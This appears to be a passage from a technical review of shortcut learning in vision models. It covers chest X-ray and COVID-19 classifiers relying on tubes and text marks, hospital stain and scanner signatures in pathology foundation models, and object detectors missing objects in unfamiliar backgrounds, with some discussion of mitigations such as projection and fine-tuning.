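| Benchmark | Questions | Errors corrected | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SpuBench | 2,400 | 464 | 18 (0.75%) |
| POPE | 4,000 | 940 | 12 (0.30%) |
| AMBER | 4,000 | 1,342 | 14 (0.35%) |

Most of the new errors involved small, distant, hidden or ambiguous objects. Context can be legitimate evidence for identifying such objects, so some loss of accuracy is expected.

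The number of corrected errors is less certain. These counts imply that the treated model has an accuracy of 78.3% on MM-SpuBench, but another table in the paper gives 71.9% for what appears to be the same model. If the lower figure is correct, PURGE either corrected fewer errors or introduced more.

On Waterbirds, PURGE-M raised the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-50 version of CLIP from 44.9% to 79.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning on data derived from Waterbirds reached 77.1%, so unlearning added little for the worst group. Unlearning preserved average accuracy much better, at 90.9% compared with 81.3% for fine-tuning.

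### Low-rank penalties on large backbones

A limited literature search found no test of a nuclear-norm or other low-rank feature penalty on CLIP or DINOv2. The search did not cover SigLIP 2 or DINOv3. Shi and colleagues used a ResNet-50, and Zhong and colleagues also present the penalty as a method for networks such as ResNet. Zhong and colleagues' own alternative, ProjectionNet, did about as well as the penalty or better.

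The closest evidence is indirect. The ViT-B that improved slightly with the truncated nuclear norm had been trained on X-rays rather than web images. Reducing DINOv2's features to their 20 strongest directions hurt performance on Waterbirds, but this was done after training, so the backbone could not move bird information into the remaining directions.

A test on a large backbone would also need to separate the penalty's effect from the backbone's. On DomainBed, a larger backbone improved ERM++ far more than the nuclear norm improved ordinary training, so we would learn almost nothing about the penalty by comparing a penalised CLIP model with an ordinary ResNet-50.

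Pretraining data further complicates the comparison, because a large model may score well on a held-out domain only because it saw similar images during pretraining. Several DomainBed datasets hold out sketches or clip art, and web-scale collections almost certainly contain both. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained CLIP models on different mixtures of image types and found that models trained on a wider variety generalised better. Clip art and paintings were especially helpful for recognising sketches.

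A fair test would fine-tune the same CLIP or DINOv2 backbone with and without the penalty, using the same data and tuning effort for both. It would then measure accuracy on images with changed backgrounds, using both the original head and a new one trained on biased images.

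## Perception failures in medicine and driving

A classifier that relies on background features can mistake a waterbird for a landbird, which is harmless. The same kind of mistake can leave a patient untreated if it occurs on a chest X-ray, or cause a car's camera system to miss a pedestrian. Medical researchers have measured this problem in images of real patients. The evidence for driving is more limited and comes mainly from edited photographs of everyday objects.

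### Chest tubes and untreated patients

The classic medical shortcut is the chest tube, which doctors use to treat pneumothorax (air around the lung). A classifier that detects the tube instead of the pneumothorax works worst for patients without a tube, whose condition doctors may not have noticed yet.

He and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect pneumothorax from RAD-DINO features of the X-rays they used to test concept erasure. The classifier's score separated images with a tube from images without one with an AUC of 90.9%, about the same as its 90.7% for pneumothorax itself. If the score depended only on the diagnosis, its AUC for the tube could not exceed 88.6%. The classifier therefore responds to the tube or to something that accompanies it, such as the severity of the pneumothorax.

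The same experiment tests projection on patients with untreated pneumothorax, who matter most here. The first row of the table compares their X-rays with X-rays that show neither pneumothorax nor a tube, so the model can't use the tube as a shortcut.

| AUC for pneumothorax | Original features | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, images without a tube | 88.6% | 80.8% | 85.4% |
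| Small neural network, all images | 91.8% | 89.7% | 90.3% |

Both projections made the linear classifier worse at finding untreated pneumothorax, apparently because they removed useful signs of disease along with signs of the tube. The neural network's performance fell much less, so most of the information about the disease remained in the features, in a nonlinear form.

### Text marks on COVID-19 X-rays

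Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Researchers now use the name for models that give the right answer for the wrong reason. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for this behaviour in models that learn features without labels for any particular task (*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025).

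Their medical test imitates the start of the pandemic, when few X-rays of COVID-19 existed. They combined 2,597 older X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 from a public GitHub collection. All 342 COVID-positive images came from GitHub, along with 193 negative ones. They trained a classifier on features from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to radiology images and their captions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on positive and negative images.

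| Test images | Balanced accuracy | Negative images called positive |
|---|---|---|
| All | 88.6% | 14% |
| GitHub only | 75.2% | 40% |

The classifier's false-alarm rate was about 14% on all 70 negative test images, but about 40% on the 25 that came from GitHub. Both rates count the same ten or so errors, because the classifier got all 45 negative images from NIH right. Anyone who looked only at the overall score would have missed the high GitHub rate, because the easy NIH images diluted the errors. With only 25 images, the 40% is imprecise (95% confidence interval about 21% to 61%), but even 21% would be a serious problem in a clinic.

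Kauffmann and colleagues used a technique called BiLRP to find the cause of the false alarms. The similarity of two images is the inner product of their feature vectors, which is a sum of products. BiLRP traces these products back through the network's layers to pairs of regions, one in each image. For pairs of COVID-positive X-rays, much of the similarity came from text-like marks in both images. If positive and negative GitHub images carry similar marks, a classifier that relies on the marks will confuse the two. The two collections probably differ in other ways, so the marks may explain only part of the false alarms.

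The general-purpose CLIP had a similar weakness. A classifier trained on its features to distinguish eight ImageNet classes of truck and van scored 85.0%, but only 80.5% after the researchers put a logo on every test image. They then edited one early layer of CLIP by removing the feature maps that responded most to text. This restored accuracy on the images with the logo to 85.0%, and accuracy on the original images was 85.2%. They did not test the edit on the X-rays, where the marks could do more harm.

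The type of pretraining affects which shortcut a model learns. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which train on altered copies of images without captions, lost almost no accuracy when the logo appeared. On photographs of fish, however, their features responded mainly to people. When Kauffmann and colleagues kept only photographs with people and balanced the classes, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. They attribute the models' response to people to random cropping during training, because a person in the centre of the image is often enough to match two crops.

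A change of equipment or software can expose a model's reliance on a shortcut, even when the change improves the images. In one test, a simple model for finding manufacturing defects missed 4% of defective products. After a switch to a better image-resizing method, it missed 26%, because it had relied on fine pixel noise that the new method smoothed away. Blurring every input raised the model's F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, from 0.80 to 0.93.

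### Hospital signatures in tissue images

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin, stained slices of tissue. Laboratories use different stains and scanners, which leave a signature across the whole image. Pathology foundation models are large backbones pretrained on such images, and hospitals can train small classifiers on the models' features.

In public training data, the signature can correlate with the diagnosis. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes this problem in The Cancer Genome Atlas, which has tissue from more than 140 institutions. Each tissue source code stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so anything that identifies the code also identifies the cancer type. This resembles Waterbirds-100%, where the background always matches the bird.

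de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured the signature in ten models. They took 2,000 small image patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar features and computed

robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

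If 35 of the 50 neighbours share the cancer type and 47 share the centre, the index is 35/47, or about 0.74. Phikon-v2 had this score. Of the ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, with 1.2. A linear classifier on Phikon-v2's features identified the centre correctly 99.3% of the time but the cancer type only 83.0% of the time.

These figures show that the features encode which centre a patch came from. To find out whether this causes errors, de Jong and colleagues examined a classifier that gives each patch the most common label among its nearest neighbours. When the classifier confused breast and colon cancer, they checked where the misleading neighbours came from. Both cancers had images from five centres, so about 20% of these neighbours would come from the patch's own centre if the centre's signature had no effect. In Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did.

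*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 20 models, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. *Nature Communications* published the study in June 2026. Every model was sensitive to differences between centres, and the less robust ones could cause major diagnostic errors. The models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on the study's robustness index, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025). This index is not comparable with the ratio above. Models with more training data tended to score higher.

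Kömen and colleagues also tried to correct the problem without retraining the models. Stain normalisation gives the images similar colours, and batch correction adjusts the features to reduce differences between centres. Choosing a more robust model and applying these corrections considerably reduced the risk of errors but did not eliminate it.

Differences in stain and scanner do not always impair a model's diagnoses. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner. Three (UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN) were encouragingly robust, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied stains.

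### Removing the hospital signature

Scanning the same tissue on several machines gives researchers exactly the pairs they need to separate tissue from scanner. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) uses them to train a small network on top of a pathology model's features. Let A₁ and A₂ be the new features of specimen A on scanners 1 and 2, and let B₁ be those of another specimen on scanner 1. The loss is

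(1 − α) d(A₁, A₂)² + α max(0, r − d(A₁, B₁))²

where d is one minus the cosine similarity. Training pulls together the two scans of specimen A and pushes apart different specimens from the same scanner until their distance reaches r. The setting α balances the two goals. Without the push, the network could satisfy the loss by giving every image the same features.

Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues at the company Waiv changed the backbones themselves in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). They fine-tuned ten pathology models and scored them with Kömen and colleagues' index.

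| Model | Index before | Index after |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten models | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Phikon | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

All ten models improved, and average performance on three sets of other pathology tasks rose too. For example, the average score on 63 slide-level tasks went from 54.9 to 56.6. Some models still need much improvement. On lymph node images, Phikon's index rose only from 0.01 to 0.24.

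Filiot and colleagues clustered those lymph-node images, which come from five Dutch centres absent from the fine-tuning data, using only Phikon-v2's features. They then measured how well the clusters matched the true centres and diagnoses, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Before fine-tuning, the clusters scored 0.46 for the centre and 0.00 for the presence of cancer. Afterwards, they scored 0.01 for the centre and 0.67 for cancer.

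Before fine-tuning, the leading direction in Phikon-v2's features separated scanners rather than tissue types. A truncated nuclear norm would leave such a direction unpenalised, so it could preserve information about the hospital while shrinking weaker signs of disease. In the most direct test of a low-rank penalty on a medical shortcut, Park and colleagues' rank loss raised the error rate on X-rays whose source suggested the wrong diagnosis. Low-Rank Feature Learning has no comparable test. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, report fewer traces of the source dataset in pathology features, but their method uses a low-rank update to the network's weights and does not penalise the rank of the features.

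Projection has had little testing on hospital signatures. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) compares scanner corrections, including a related method that shrinks a subspace of the features, on 48 slides and five scanners. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) compares projection with retraining on generated images, but only for synthetic squares and celebrity faces. For linear classifiers on frozen features, projection removed 53.4% of the error on the squares and 22.6% on the faces, while retraining removed 84.7% and 70.6%.

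They did apply the retraining method to a hospital shortcut. They trained a tumour classifier on tissue images in which the hospital always predicted the label, then repaired it as follows:

1. Move an image's features along one direction and generate the matching image.
2. Check whether the classifier changes its answer.
3. If the answer changes but the tumour status does not, add the new image to the training set with the original label.

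On 1,000 test images balanced across hospital and diagnosis, the repair removed an average of 35% of the error, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points over four runs. A separate classifier, trained without the shortcut, classified each edit by whether it had changed the tumour status. The test is optimistic because a hospital with such a classifier would not need the repair.

### Objects that detectors miss in unfamiliar scenes

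A car's vision system must locate objects before it can classify them. An object detector does both by drawing a labelled box around each object. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tested five detectors on MS-COCO photographs that contained a single object from one of 30 classes, including vehicles and animals. The study kept the object and replaced the background with a scene from Places365.

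The table compares the results with those on the original photographs. Average precision, the usual score for detectors, combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are correct.

| Detector | Average precision kept | Missed objects | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 81% | +90% | −61% |
| D-FINE | 87% | +152% | −33% |
| Faster R-CNN | 89% | +227% | −42% |
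| RF-DETR | 78% | +184% | −53% |
| YOLO26 | 93% | +159% | −48% |

Faster R-CNN kept 89% of its average precision even though it missed more than three times as many objects, because a drop in false detections offset much of the loss. Part of that drop probably comes from the test itself, since Zlotnikov and colleagues chose new scenes without detectable objects. For a car, avoiding a false detection of a rubbish bin doesn't make up for missing a cyclist.

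The increases are relative, so the number of additional failures depends on how often each detector failed before. If Faster R-CNN had originally missed 5 of every 100 objects, it would now miss about 16.

Lowering the detectors' confidence threshold would recover only some of these objects, because the detectors often proposed no box that a lower threshold could accept. For the fifth of cases with the least typical scenes, the share of objects with any candidate box fell by 22.5%. Among objects that still had a candidate, average confidence fell by only 3.3%.

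The effect also appeared in unedited photographs, though more weakly, so pasting cannot explain all of it. Zlotnikov and colleagues ranked 36,335 objects by how often each type of object appears in the kind of scene around it, then split them into fifths. Detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least typical fifth than in the middle one, but they also missed 8% to 23% more in the most typical fifth. The fifths probably contain different mixtures of objects, which could explain some of these differences.

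The researchers then retrained YOLO26 after adding about 11,000 edited images to its training set. They tried five kinds of edit. Only one changed the background, and the others moved, turned or resized the object. On unedited test images, the retrained detector missed 8.9% to 21.1% fewer objects, depending on the edit. It also produced 22% to 36% more detections. If many of the extra detections are false, a car might brake for objects that aren't there.

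### Evidence from street scenes

A limited search found no driving study from 2025 or 2026 that changed only the scene around pedestrians or vehicles and reported miss rates. It also found no investigation that attributed a crash to a background shortcut, and no study that tested a low-rank penalty, projection or layer edit against this failure in driving. The *ContextShift* results come from general photographs and composites, so they show that detectors can fail this way but not how often detectors in cars do.

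The closest simulated test involves classifying vehicles rather than detecting them. Roder and Schweighofer tested AutoBackSwap on generated images of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in urban, highway, rural and off-road scenes. Apart from AutoBackSwap and an earlier method that uses exact outlines of the vehicles, most methods for reducing reliance on spurious features failed almost completely.

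*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested detectors on pedestrians on real streets with some body parts hidden, for example behind a parked car. Hiding a joint in the lower body raised the miss rate by an average of 21.1 percentage points, compared with 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. These increases come from missing visual information about the person, which suppressing the background would not restore.

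The surroundings can also make a model predict an event that does not happen. *Occlusion-Aware Diffusion Model for Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (2025) describes a car approaching a corner where a pedestrian is standing still. The car's movement makes the pedestrian appear to drift relative to the kerb and buildings, and the model wrongly predicts that the pedestrian will cross.

An average miss rate can hide the most dangerous cases. Suppose 1% of pedestrians are in unusual scenes, and a detector misses 30% of them but only 2% of pedestrians in ordinary scenes. Its overall miss rate is 2.28%, close to the 2% it would have if unusual scenes caused no extra errors. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) therefore separates clearly visible pedestrians near the car from distant ones and from those hidden by objects or other people. These categories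 show when a detector misses someone directly in front of the car, but they would have to be split further by scene to reveal a background shortcut.

### Context that a safe system should keep

The pedestrian at the corner shows why removing all context would be a mistake. The paper attributes the error to missing information about the kerb and the car's own movement, so the model needs to make better use of the scene. Context also helps models recognise partly hidden objects, the subject of *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context* (2025). A head above a parked car near a crossing is good evidence of a pedestrian, even if the same few pixels would mean little elsewhere.

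In medicine, the same feature can be useful for one task and misleading for another. A system that checks whether a chest tube is placed correctly must detect the tube. Text on an X-ray may mark the left or right side of the body, so removing all of a model's sensitivity to text could discard information that a doctor needs. By contrast, the make of the scanner is of little use to a pathology classifier once it has corrected for differences in image quality.

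For driving, a reasonable rule is that context may make a system more likely to detect a hidden pedestrian but should never make it miss a visible one. Testing this requires scenes with clearly visible people in unusual places, partly hidden people in ordinary places, and no people in places where pedestrians usually appear. The last group is needed because a system that relies too much on context may report people who are absent, as vision-language models do with other objects.
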